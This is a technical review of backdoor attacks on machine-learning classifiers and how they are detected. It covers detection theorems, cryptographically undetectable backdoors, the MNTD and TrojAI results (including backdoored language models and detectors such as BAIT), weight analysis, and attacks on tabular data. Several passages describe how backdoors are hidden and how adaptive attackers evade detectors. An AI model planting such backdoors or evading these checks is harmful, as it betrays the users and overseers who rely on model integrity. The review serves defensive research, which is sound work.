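The theorem contradicts the claim that small datasets help. *N* must exceed the bound, so a defender with fewer samples can only handle a smaller alphabet. But the theorem allows the detector unlimited computing time, so it leaves out the practical advantage that a small dataset takes less work to examine.

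These are also worst-case results. The proof uses clean data in which every possible sample is equally common, which for images would mean a dataset of random noise. Real photographs and forests are far from uniform, and a defender who knows how they differ has more information to use. Pichler and colleagues rule out a detector that works against every attack on every kind of data, but they say explicitly that detection can succeed in specific scenarios.

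Their illustration of an adaptive attacker has only two features. The defender measures each sample along one direction in the plane and tests whether the measurements follow the expected bell curve. The attacker knows the direction and moves the triggered points without changing the curve. With 150 samples and a poisoning rate of 50%, the test detected no significant deviation (p = 0.24). A scatter plot of the same points would show two extra clusters, so a defender using a method the attacker did not anticipate could easily find this backdoor.

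### How rules on the data could help

Pichler and colleagues do not analyse road maps or valid ranges. Their formulas suggest two ways such rules could restore detection, but this is an inference from the theorems, not a proven result.

First, rules reduce the alphabet. The 44 yes-or-no columns of the forest table could take 2^44 combinations, about 18 trillion, but only 160 are possible because each row has exactly one wilderness area and one soil type. The ten measurements still leave a very large alphabet. Even if each took only 100 different values, there would be 1.6 × 10^22 possible rows before counting the label, and the bound would be about 60 billion rows, compared with the 581,012 in the table.

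Second, rules can restrict which distributions the defender has to consider, and the gain could be much larger. Suppose every poisoned sample breaks a rule that clean samples always obey, such as staying on the road. The clean and poisoned distributions then never overlap, so β is zero and the bound disappears. The detector only has to look for one sample that breaks the rule. It makes a mistake only if the attacker has poisoned the data but none of the samples it checks is poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 1%, checking 230 samples brings the error probability below 5%, however large the alphabet is.

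An attacker who obeys the rules removes this advantage, because his samples lie among the permitted ones. The defender may still benefit if the rules leave few plausible distributions for clean data. Pichler and colleagues prove that when a detector can learn to recognise data from outside the clean distribution, a type 1 detector with enough clean samples gets as close as desired to the error of a type 3 detector, which knows the attack. Experiments are needed to determine whether maps and physical limits make vehicle paths predictable enough for this.

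### Why simple models are easier to defend

Detection depends on the complexity of the model as well as on the data. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies input inspection as a game about a known class of models, such as all linear classifiers.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest model *f* from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution becomes the trigger.
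3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and must work out which.

The defender can read the whole model and run it on any number of random inputs. The trigger here is one complete input, whereas the same sticker or set of column values can appear in many inputs.

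The result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can separate any three points that are not in a row, whichever labels the points have, but they cannot do this for any set of four points. Linear classifiers with two features therefore have a VC dimension of 3. In general, the VC dimension of linear classifiers is the number of features plus one, so it is 11 with 10 features and 3,073 with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

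Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible probability of winning is

1 − *c* · VC · ε

where *c* stays between fixed limits as the VC dimension grows. The defender can always win half the time by guessing, so the probability never falls below ½.

The defender's winning strategy is to take a majority vote over many predictions. For each prediction, the defender draws a new small random sample of inputs, records the suspect model's outputs on them and uses these to predict the output for the input in question. If most predictions disagree with the model's actual output, the defender reports a backdoor. Each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, few enough that it has at least an 80% chance of containing no input on which *f* and *f*\* differ. Most predictions therefore use only outputs that the backdoor did not change. Each sample must also be large enough to give accurate predictions,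 which takes more inputs for a class with a higher VC dimension.

The steps of the proof give rough numbers. If the backdoor affects at most one input in 10,000, then with enough votes the defender of the linear classifier with 10 features loses the game less than 2% of the time. For the linear image classifier, the same calculation gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee would match the smaller model's only if the backdoor affected at most one input in about 2.8 million.

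This is the clearest theoretical support for the claim that fewer features help, but it depends on both models being linear. A decision tree with 10,000 leaves can give each of 10,000 different values in a single column its own leaf, so its VC dimension is at least 10,000, more than three times that of the linear image classifier.

Very small inputs do not help a defender detect a backdoor if the model can be any function. Ten yes-or-no columns allow 1,024 rows, and the class of all functions on them has a VC dimension of 1,024. An attacker can change the answer for one row, and a defender who lists the model's answers for all 1,024 rows still cannot tell which one is wrong. The full proof that the vote is close to optimal uses the same idea.

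In general, the vote can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently defend any class it can efficiently learn, including linear classifiers. For decision trees with yes-or-no inputs, they found a much faster check, in which the defender flags any input that ends up at a leaf too deep in the tree.

To see why this works, suppose all inputs are equally likely and the honest tree has 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 20 with probability 1/2^20, so the chance that it reaches any leaf at depth 20 or more is at most 0.1%. Now suppose the trigger reaches depth *a* in the honest tree and depth *b* in the backdoored one. The trees disagree on every input that follows both paths, which is at least 1/2^(*a*+*b*) of all inputs. If the attacker wants them to disagree on at most one input in a trillion, *a* + *b* must be at least 40. The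 trigger is random, so *a* is almost certainly below 20, which means *b* must be above 20.

The check is less useful against a backdoor that affects more inputs. If the trees may disagree on one input in 10,000, *a* + *b* only has to be 14, and clean inputs often reach leaves at depth 10 in a tree of this size. The proof also assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which is never true of real tables. An honest but unusual applicant could also reach a deep leaf. Pruning, which cuts deep branches off a tree, relies on a similar idea in practice.

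The result is negative for a more powerful class of models, all moderately sized Boolean circuits, which can express any calculation that a computer can finish in a moderate number of steps on an input of fixed length. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change such a circuit's answer on one input and then scramble the circuit so that no efficient defender can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but an attacker who builds the model himself does not have to rely on it.

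The main limitation of these results is that they assume a random trigger. Christiano and colleagues make this assumption because an attacker who could choose the trigger would find it too easy to plant an undetectable backdoor. Real attackers do choose their triggers, however. The borrower who sets three columns to their most common values picked that trigger because it looks normal, so the formula gives no guarantee against him.

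### How much room cryptography needs

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. A dishonest company could sell applicants a service that changes the last few bits of the loan amount they request so that the model approves the loan. The paper describes two main ways to hide such a backdoor, which have different requirements for the input.

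The first uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model treats part of each input as a signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer that the attacker wrote into another bit, and otherwise it behaves normally. A defender who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to detect the backdoor, but a defender who can read the model's weights might find the part that checks signatures. The construction works with any classifier, but the proof requires inputs longer than *n* + 1 bits for a signature of *n* bits.

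For this attack, the number of bits in a row matters more than the number of columns. A 512-bit signature, for example, would not fit in the ten measurements in the forest table, because a row would hold only about 140 bits even if each measurement could take 10,000 values. The signature would easily fit in a HIGGS row of 64-bit numbers. The attacker could store it in the last 25 binary digits of each of the 21 basic features, which changes no value by more than about one part in 130 million, and recalculate the other seven features to match.

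Rounding is a simple defence here. If the bank or laboratory rounds every value to six significant figures before the model receives it, each of the 21 features keeps about 20 bits. The total is about 420 bits, fewer than the 513 the signature needs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the attacker could store the signature in the last bit of 513 of them. Coarser rounding would remove those bits, but he could use the next ones and still have enough room. In this case, the smaller input favours the defender if he rounds the values.

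Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a related defence that averages the model's answers over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. This protects against changes to the input that are much smaller than the noise. They warn that an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, and that too much noise makes the model useless.

Their second construction resists detection even by a defender who can read every weight and has the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that uses cosine functions with random weights as the network's first layer and trains only the last layer. The attacker replaces the random weights with others that look equally random but have a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every unit and therefore the model's decision. Finding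 the pattern is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

The guarantee is that no algorithm can detect the backdoor in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of input features *d*, which implies little about any fixed small *d*. For a table with 28 columns, even an exponential search may be feasible. Extra digits in each column can compensate for a small *d* with signatures, but not here, because the secret vector has one coordinate per feature.

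This construction also has a weakness that does not depend on size. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the secret can efficiently find input changes at least as powerful as the planted one. Their own construction avoids this problem and extends to deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* integer inputs into *m* values, with *m* much smaller than *n*, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. The attacker picks a secret list of *n* numbers, each +1 or −1, and generates the matrix so that it maps the list almost to zero. Adding the list to any input then gives a different input with nearly the same output, which is a weaker form of control than choosing the target output.

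No defender, however powerful, can reliably tell the altered weights from honest ones when the number of input values, *n*, is much larger than the number after compression, *m*. The total variation distance between the two distributions of weights is at most about √(*m*/*n*), and the attacker's advantage over people without the secret grows roughly as 2^(*n*/*m*). Compressing the 3,072 values of an image to 64 gives a bound of about 0.14 on the distance and an advantage on the order of 2^48. Compressing 28 columns to seven gives 0.5 and 2^4. These figures leave out constants and smaller factors, but the difference between the image and the 28-column table is very large.

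A defender can also try every possible secret when the input is small. There are about 268 million lists of 28 signs, which an ordinary computer can check, but more than 10^924 lists of 3,072. Finding a list that the matrix maps almost to zero would remove the attacker's advantage, since the defender would know the weakness too. It would not prove that anyone planted the list, because matrices generated honestly at random also have such lists. On a table like the forest data, checking constraints would also help, because adding or subtracting 1 in every column would break the rule that each row has one soil type.

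Researchers have also begun to extend this kind of result to ordinary image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide a faint signal in a few coordinates of a network's fully connected layers and cover it with random noise. They prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from a clean network with the same kind of noise, assuming that such sparse signals are hard to find in high dimensions. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that normal training does not produce networks with this added noise. They propose a different backdoor and conjecture that it is undetectable in practice.

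Both of these attacks hide the signal in the network's internal layers, whose width the designer chooses. A network that takes a table with 28 columns as input can still have a layer of a thousand units. A small number of input features would therefore not protect the defender by itself, although both groups tested their attacks only on images.

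## The same detectors tested on several kinds of data

Most papers on backdoor detection use one kind of data and their own triggers and models, so their scores are hard to compare. Two projects tested model inspection on several kinds of data. Researchers at the University of Illinois tried one detector on images, speech, text and electricity readings, and the US research programme TrojAI ran competitions on data ranging from traffic signs to malware. Detection did not become steadily easier as the input got smaller in either project.

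### A classifier that learns to recognise backdoors

Neural Cleanse assumes that a trigger is small. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, avoid such assumptions by training a second model to learn the signs of a backdoor from examples. Their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), has four steps:

1. The defender trains many "shadow models" for the same task as the suspect model. Half are clean and half have randomly generated backdoors.
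2. The defender feeds ten artificial inputs, or queries, to each shadow model and joins the outputs into one list. A ten-class model gives 100 numbers.
3. A small neural network, the meta-classifier, learns to predict from this list whether a model has a backdoor. The same training adjusts the queries, so that clean and backdoored models respond to them as differently as possible.
4. The defender sends the final queries to the suspect model and passes its outputs to the meta-classifier.

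The random backdoors all follow the formula that Neural Cleanse uses for a trigger, with a transparency α added:

*x′* = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · ((1 − α) · *t* + α · *x*)

Here *m* is again the mask, and *t* is the pattern. A small mask with α = 0 gives a patch, while a mask over the whole input with α near 0.9 gives a faint blend. The formula works for pixels, sound and electricity readings. For text, Xu and colleagues insert one or two random words. Their poisoning rates range from 5% to 50%, which is high and may make the backdoors easier to find.

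The defender has only 2% of the original training data, so the shadow models are less accurate than the models under inspection, reaching 39% on CIFAR-10 compared with 61%. Training 4,096 shadow models for handwritten digits took about 14 hours on one graphics card, but checking a suspect model then took under three milliseconds.

The table shows how well MNTD and four older methods detected patch triggers, or inserted words for text. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A dash means the method could not run.

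| Detector | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Speech | Smart meters | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| MNTD, trained on clean models only | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.94 | ≤ 0.50 |
| Activation clustering | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Spectral signatures | 0.56 | 0.88 | ≤ 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| STRIP | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 | ≤ 0.50 | – |

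The smart-meter data are the closest to tabular data. Each input records an Irish customer's electricity use over several weeks, and the model classifies the customer as a household or a business. Xu and colleagues call them tabular, although the readings also form a time series.

How easy a smart-meter backdoor is to find depends on the detector. MNTD does better on smart meters than on CIFAR-10 images, but slightly worse than on digit images and speech. The version of MNTD trained only on clean models has its best result on smart meters. But the older methods suggest that structured data makes detection harder. Activation clustering has its worst result on smart meters, STRIP is no better than guessing there, and Neural Cleanse cannot run because there are only two classes.

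How well a detector works also depends on the trigger. When the attacker blended a faint pattern over the whole series instead of replacing a few hours, activation clustering's score on smart meters rose from 0.56 to 0.93. That increase is larger than the difference between any two datasets in activation clustering's row of the table. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, because Xu and colleagues had to adapt spectral signatures and STRIP, which were not designed to judge whole models.

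MNTD can detect some backdoors that it has not seen in training. When the trigger shifted every class to the next one instead of sending all inputs to one target, MNTD scored at least 0.98 on digits, CIFAR-10 and smart meters. It scored lower on unfamiliar network architectures, between 0.81 and 0.90 on photographs of cats and dogs.

An adaptive attacker who knows the queries and the meta-classifier can defeat the basic method by adding the meta-classifier's score to the training loss, so that the model learns to look clean while it learns the backdoor. Every model trained this way escaped detection, and accuracy and attack success barely fell.

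Xu and colleagues respond by giving the meta-classifier random weights, which the defender keeps secret, and training only the queries. The attacker can then only train against a random meta-classifier of their own. Under this attack, this version scored 0.97 on smart meters with patch triggers, against 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and film reviews and 0.89 on digits and speech. With blended triggers, it scored 0.90 on speech, 0.89 on smart meters, 0.82 on digits and 0.76 on CIFAR-10. The smart meter scores are the paper's most encouraging results for structured data, although speech does about as well with blended triggers. An attacker might do better by training against many random meta-classifiers instead of one.

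### The TrojAI competitions

TrojAI began in 2020 and tested far more kinds of model. According to Reese and colleagues, its test team built 19,264 models in 27 collections and planted backdoors in about half of them. In a typical detection round, the team published some of the models, labeled as clean or backdoored, and kept the rest hidden as a test set and a holdout set. Competitors submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, which the test team ran offline on its own machines.

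This arrangement kept competitors from examining the hidden models by hand. They could still learn something about the test set by submitting repeatedly, about twice a day, so the holdout set served as a check. In the examples Reese and colleagues examined from one image round, detectors often did much better on the published models than on the hidden ones, but not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set.

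The backdoors differed greatly between rounds:

- **Traffic signs.** The trigger was a coloured polygon or a filter over the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An agent, which learns by trial and error to earn rewards, had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Its input was 147 numbers describing the nearby squares. In LavaWorld, the trigger rescaled these numbers in a way that never happens naturally. In Randomized LavaWorld, it was a cross of five lava squares, which can occur by chance, so it was an in-range trigger. Either trigger made the agent walk into lava.
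- **PDF malware.** The model received 135 statistics about a file, such as its page count. The test team set between three and 30 of the most important features to their most or least common values, which also makes an in-range trigger. It left the labels unchanged and discarded any altered sample that could not be a real PDF.
- **Android malware.** The trigger changed only the permissions and hardware components that an app lists in its manifest file.
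- **Network traffic.** The model received the first 784 bytes of a connection, arranged as a 28-by-28 grey picture, and had to recognise commands sent to hijacked computers. The trigger changed only the content of the packets, leaving their headers valid.
- **Language models.** In the first round, a fixed phrase produced a fixed response.

The next table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for eight rounds. The model sizes are averages calculated from each collection's total storage.

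| Round | Size of one model | Published models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, February 2021 | 119 MB | 1,007 | 0.93 |
| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 145 MB | 288 | 0.99 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.17 MB | 120 | 0.99 |
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | 0.32 MB | 238 | 1.00 |
| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | 69 MB | 222 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 8.3 MB | 120 | 0.99 |
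| Network traffic, February 2024 | 61 MB | 48 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12.7 GB | 12 | 1.00 |

The scores do not depend consistently on input size. Detectors did very well on PDF files with 135 features, LavaWorld with 147 numbers, and street scenes with many more values. They did worst on network traffic, where each input has 784 bytes, the same as the number of pixels in a handwritten digit image. The detector that scored 0.72 also gave high probabilities to wrong answers for some of the traffic models. Its average cross-entropy, a penalty for wrong probabilities, was 0.97, while answering "50%" for every model would have given 0.69.

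The result for language models is weaker than it looks because there were only 12 hidden models. If six had backdoors, a detector that misses one in three would still catch all six about 9% of the time. The triggers were also unusually easy to find. One was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a backdoored model given the word "mercury" would complete the phrase.

BAIT, one of the detectors with a perfect score in that round, also averaged 0.98 on a larger set of 125 language models. It searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger, by trying each word or word fragment in the vocabulary as the start of a response and checking whether the model then continues with unusual certainty. This works because the response is a fixed text. For later models, the test team used backdoors that make the model answer the question correctly and then add a related advertisement, which may be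 worded differently each time.

The best detector for the lava agents measured how strongly each input pushed the agent towards each action. Clean agents reacted against lava, and backdoored ones often did not. A version developed for LavaWorld scored 0.98 on Randomized LavaWorld without adjustment, even though the second trigger looked like normal lava. Strict structure may help here because lava is known in advance to be bad for the agent, while there is no similar rule for how a model should react to a pixel. However, the detector learned from labelled agents, so it is unclear how much this prior knowledge contributed to its success.

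These competitions were only a partial test against adaptive attackers. Before the Android round, the test team tried existing detectors to make the round difficult. The best scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on the hardest kind of trigger, yet competitors later reached 0.99. A competing team from Indiana University went further and designed an attack called GRASP specifically to evade trigger inversion. GRASP makes the model's output change less sharply around triggered inputs, and the team found that it bypassed gradient-based searches.

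### Weight analysis and the size of the model

Several of the best TrojAI results came from weight analysis, which looks for a backdoor in a model's weights without running the model. A team at the International Computer Science Institute calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the minimum, maximum and average weight and how the weights vary together, then trained an ordinary classifier on them, using the published models as labelled examples.

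This approach scored 0.99 on PDF malware, Android malware and LavaWorld. It scored 0.95 on Randomized LavaWorld, whose models are about 200 times larger than LavaWorld's. Its score fell to 0.75 in an object detection round and to 0.72 on network traffic.

Reese and colleagues explain that a small network has few spare weights, so a backdoor requires large changes to some of them, while a large network can spread the same effect over many tiny changes. When they kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed, detection was less accurate on larger models. This is the programme's closest thing to a controlled test, but they interpret it cautiously because larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more training examples. Some architectures may also show backdoors more clearly than others of similar size.

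If this explanation is right, small inputs make backdoors easier to detect mainly when they lead people to use small models. They could even make detection harder if the network is still large, because Reese and colleagues argue that a backdoor is hardest to see when a network has far more capacity than its task needs. The network-traffic models are an example, since they use large architectures designed for photographs to sort 784-byte inputs into two classes. A bank that uses an oversized network for a simple loan table might have the same problem.

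Weight analysis also depends on having suitable reference models. One version lists all of a model's weights, subtracts those of a known clean model and looks for a simple boundary that separates clean models from backdoored ones. This works well when the suspect models started from the same public model, because most of the remaining difference comes from their later training. It works much less well when each model started from random weights, since two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order.

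Sorting the weights by size partly solves this problem. It raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign models trained from random weights. But it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture in the September 2022 round, whose training started from pre-trained models, because it discarded useful information about the weights' positions. Whether a model starts from random or pre-trained weights can therefore matter more than the kind of data it uses.

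A method from a team at the University of California, San Diego, uses only the weights in the last layer. A trigger that works on all inputs tends to give the target class unusually large positive weights, which a standard test for a single outlier can find. The test divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. With two classes, the gap equals the range, so the result is always 1 and the test, like the Neural Cleanse index, cannot work on a two-class table.

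The last layer may also be a poor place to look for signs of a trigger. Another group in the programme measured how much of its capacity each part of a network uses. In small networks, it found that information about a class was spread over many layers, and that the last layers were less informative about triggers than earlier ones.

None of these weight-analysis scores comes from a test against an attacker who trains the model so that its weights look normal. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker could undermine the method.

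### Natural backdoors and false alarms

Clean models can have the same weakness as backdoored ones. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 56 models downloaded from the internet, including 40 for images and 14 for text. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Detectors designed for planted backdoors found at most 65.

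One natural trigger, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, made a standard image model give the same wrong answer for 94% of 50,000 pictures. Tao and colleagues compare it with a planted trigger almost five times as large in area. Adding another natural trigger, the word "tomatoes", changed a review classifier's answer on 90% of the test reviews. The researchers attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and less to the architecture and training method.

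A trigger inversion detector that reported a backdoor whenever it found a working trigger would flag all 56 clean models if its search were this thorough. A weaker search would produce fewer false alarms, but only by missing real weaknesses. Trigger size does not solve the problem either, because natural triggers are often smaller than planted ones.

Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major issue throughout TrojAI. In object detection, a patch that nobody had planted could fool a clean model more than half the time, while a search for a real trigger often recovered a version that worked only 50% to 70% of the time, so a threshold based on attack success alone could not separate such patches from real triggers.

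The test team tried to limit this problem by training its models to resist small adversarial changes and by requiring high accuracy. Models that buyers find online may not meet these standards, so a detector would probably raise more false alarms on them than it did in the competitions.

One of the competing teams developed a filter called Ex-Ray to recognise natural triggers. Suppose a trigger makes a model mistake class A for class B. Ex-Ray finds the internal features that normally distinguish the two classes by swapping values between samples until each is classified as the other. If the trigger works through mostly the same features, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. The team reports that Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of another detector by 17% to 41%.

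Ex-Ray might correctly classify elevation in the forest table as a natural backdoor. But it might also misclassify a planted trigger like those in the PDF round as natural, because the test team built them from the features that a clean model already relied on most. Tao and colleagues count a change as a backdoor only if a person would still put the altered input in its original class. A person can easily judge this for a photograph with a small patch, but a forest at a different elevation may be a different type of forest.

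### Why the scores do not isolate the data

The PDF and traffic-sign rounds differ in more than the number of features. The average PDF model is about 850 times smaller than the average model in the September 2022 traffic-sign round. The PDF models also choose between two classes instead of many, have different triggers and came with fewer than half as many published examples. The order of the rounds matters too, because competitors gained experience over time and the test team deliberately published fewer models. A high score on PDF files could reflect any of these differences.

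The Indiana group's theory suggests that the trigger is especially important. It compares the normal distribution of inputs and answers with the one that the backdoored model has in effect learned. The smaller the total variation distance *d* between them, the harder the backdoor should be to detect. Under a mild condition, the group proves that

(β/*Z* − (1 − Δ)/κ) · P(*B*) ≤ *d* ≤ (β/*Z*) · P(*B*)

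- P(*B*) is the share of normal inputs on which the trigger would work if someone added it.
- κ is P(*B*) divided by the share of normal inputs that already look like triggered ones.
- β measures how common triggered inputs are in what the backdoored model has learned, relative to P(*B*).
- Δ measures how much the attacker's answers for triggered inputs differ from the normal answers, from 0 for no difference to 1.
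- *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Suppose the trigger works on half of all inputs and β is 0.1. A yellow square that never appears in normal data gives a distance of about 0.048. If the trigger is a combination that already occurs in 2% of normal rows, the distance can fall to 0.029, provided those rows usually receive the target output anyway. The number of features is not in the formula, so it can matter only by changing one of these quantities, for example if a table has more normal-looking combinations than an image does.

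Another difficulty is that most TrojAI scores for different kinds of data come from different detectors. Reese and colleagues conclude that a detector that works on one kind of data often fails on another, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods. Even among image rounds, one team's detector did well on the traffic signs of December 2020 but poorly on those of August 2020 and February 2021. Another team, however, gradually learned to handle several rounds.

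The fairest comparison comes from a team at SRI International, which used the same two kinds of weight analysis on several rounds. Each scored almost the same on the September 2022 street scenes with traffic signs as on PDF malware data with 135 features. The first analysis, which summarised each layer's weights in histograms, scored 0.68 on the traffic signs and 0.67 on the malware. The second, which summarised how the weights would change in response to inputs carrying candidate triggers, scored 0.90 and 0.91.

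Because the PDF models were small, SRI's team could analyse their raw weights directly, which raised the first method's score from 0.67 to 0.80. The same analysis needed too much memory for larger networks, as ten layers with a million weights each would not fit on a 24 GB graphics card.

Even this comparison is not fully controlled. The team had 288 published traffic-sign models for training a detector but only 120 PDF models, and the smaller set may have hidden an advantage of the simpler PDF data. Training both detectors on 120 models would have removed that difference, but the models would still have differed in size, number of classes and type of trigger.

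## Tabular classifiers with simple triggers

The loan and forest examples come from *Tabdoor*, a 2023 study by Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues that was later revised under a new title. It is the most detailed test so far of simple triggers in tables, which set a few columns to fixed values. Its tables have 10 to 68 columns, so a defender can search them in ways that would be impractical for a photograph. The study includes an adaptive attacker and an attempt at exhaustive search, and in both cases the defender gained less than the small number of columns would suggest.

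### Attacks on forest, physics and loan data

Besides the forest table and HIGGS, Pleiter and colleagues used 588,892 loans from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club, with 60 numerical and eight categorical columns. The task was to classify each loan as a good or bad investment. They mainly attacked TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer, three neural networks that use attention, a mechanism that gives some parts of the input more weight than others. Without a backdoor, these networks correctly classified 94% to 96% of the forest rows, 77% to 79% of the HIGGS collisions and 66% to 67% of the loans.

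With the out-of-range trigger, poisoning 3% of the training data was enough for a success rate near 100% with every model, even in the least suitable column, and often far less was enough. The attack on TabNet in the forest table needed only 37 altered rows, or 0.01% of the training data. Someone reading rows at random would have to check about 7,000 for an even chance of finding one of them, but sorting by the trigger column would put all 37 at the top.

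At such low rates, the choice of column matters a lot. FT-Transformer learned a trigger in one HIGGS column from about 20 rows, but failed to learn one in another column from 20 times as many. In the synthetic table, where all columns had similar distributions, the columns that mattered most to the prediction also made the best triggers. The loan table showed no clear connection between the two, so a defender who checks only the most important columns could miss the trigger. Columns with tightly clustered values tended to work better than columns with evenly spread values, probably because an extreme value stands out more.

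The in-range trigger of three common values needed a higher poisoning rate, up to 3%, because the model has to learn to react to the combination but not to any of the values on its own. On HIGGS, this trigger needed up to 100 times as many altered rows as the out-of-range trigger to reach a near-perfect success rate.

The HIGGS result also shows that success rates can be misleading. A clean model already gave the target output for nearly 90% of the triggered rows, so the three common values were a natural backdoor and poisoning only had to add the last 10%. In a two-class task, even a trigger with no effect would appear to succeed sometimes, because a model that misclassifies a third of the loans will give many of them the attacker's target output by mistake.

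*CatBack* offers some evidence on small tables. It repeated the in-range attack at a poisoning rate of 2%. The attack succeeded on at least 93% of triggered rows in three large tables, but on only 2% to 19% in a census table of 32,561 people. The number of rows cannot fully explain this difference, because the success rate on a bank-marketing table about a third the size of the census table ranged from 24% to 99%, depending on the model.

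The number of columns may matter more here. The census table has five numerical columns, which allow only ten choices of three, while the loan table has 60, which allow 34,220. With only ten choices, the attacker may not find three common values that don't already appear together in clean rows. If many clean rows contain the trigger, the model learns to ignore it. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, a narrow table restricts this kind of attacker, at least when the trigger uses only numerical columns.

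Clean-label attacks can also be limited by the number of training rows in the target class. SAINT never gave the target output for more than about 75% of triggered forest rows, even when the attacker altered every training row of that class. But the attack on TabNet needed only 121 of those rows, so a defender cannot rely on the target class being rare.

### Finding the altered rows

Pleiter and colleagues tried Spectral Signatures on TabNet, scoring each training row from the 64 values that enter the network's last layer. Rows altered with out-of-range triggers were clearly separate from the clean ones. Rows with the in-range trigger also stood out in the loan table and, less clearly, in the forest table.

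On HIGGS, the scores of rows with the in-range trigger overlapped with those of clean rows. Pleiter and colleagues attribute this to the natural backdoor. A clean model already assigns most triggered rows to the target class, so poisoning does not force the network to process them unusually.

They judged the separation from histograms in which they had marked the altered rows. A defender sees the same histograms without the marks and has to decide whether to set a cutoff and, if so, where.

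The adaptive attacker tries to evade Spectral Signatures by using the values most common among rows of the target class, rather than those most common in the whole table. The dishonest borrower, for example, would copy the loan amount most common among people who repaid. His altered rows then resemble genuine rows of the target class in columns that matter to the model.

Spectral Signatures mostly failed against this trigger. It had already failed on HIGGS, so little changed there. In the forest table, the altered rows moved closer to the clean ones but remained distinguishable. A defender would still have trouble acting on that result, because a forest type the attacker had not targeted produced a similar pattern. Treating the pattern as proof of poisoning would lead the defender to discard clean rows from that class.

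The defence may have worked better on the forest table because TabNet is much more accurate on it, so the classes are probably further apart inside the network. Detection would then depend on how easy the task is, which neither the number of columns nor the number of rows determines. The attacker in this test also made only one simple change to the attack and did not optimise the trigger against the detector, so the forest result shows only that the defence withstood mild adaptation.

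A fixed in-range trigger also leaves a trace that a defender could find without a neural network. At a poisoning rate of 3%, about 11,000 rows of the forest training set would share the same three trigger values and the same label. Suppose each of these values appears in 5% of all rows. If the columns were independent, only about 46 rows would have all three. The defender could count the combinations of values in every set of three columns and look for any that are far more common than expected. There are 120 such sets for the ten numerical columns of the forest table and 34,220 for the loan table, so the search is practical for both.

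Pleiter and colleagues did not test this count as a defence. Clean data could cause false alarms, for example when software enters the same default values for many customers, and an attacker could avoid detection by varying the trigger's values from row to row. But against their trigger, the count would use the small number of columns more directly than a method designed for images does.

They also tested Fine-Pruning on an FT-Transformer backdoored with a one-column trigger in the forest table. Fine-Pruning deletes the neurons that clean data activate least and then retrains the model.

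| Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| After pruning | 70.2% | 1.7% |
| After retraining | 92.1% | 4.2% |

The pruning defence removed most of the backdoor, but the model's error rate on the forest data rose from 4.6% to 7.9%. Pleiter and colleagues had to delete half of the output neurons in the layers they pruned. Accuracy fell steadily during pruning, while the attack success rate began to fall only after they had removed about 20% of the neurons. They could use the attack success rate to decide when to stop, but a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure it.

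The retraining also used 20,000 clean rows, more than the whole bank-marketing table contains, so this defence would be harder to apply to a small dataset. The test used a single-column trigger, so it does not show whether pruning would remove one that combines three ordinary values.

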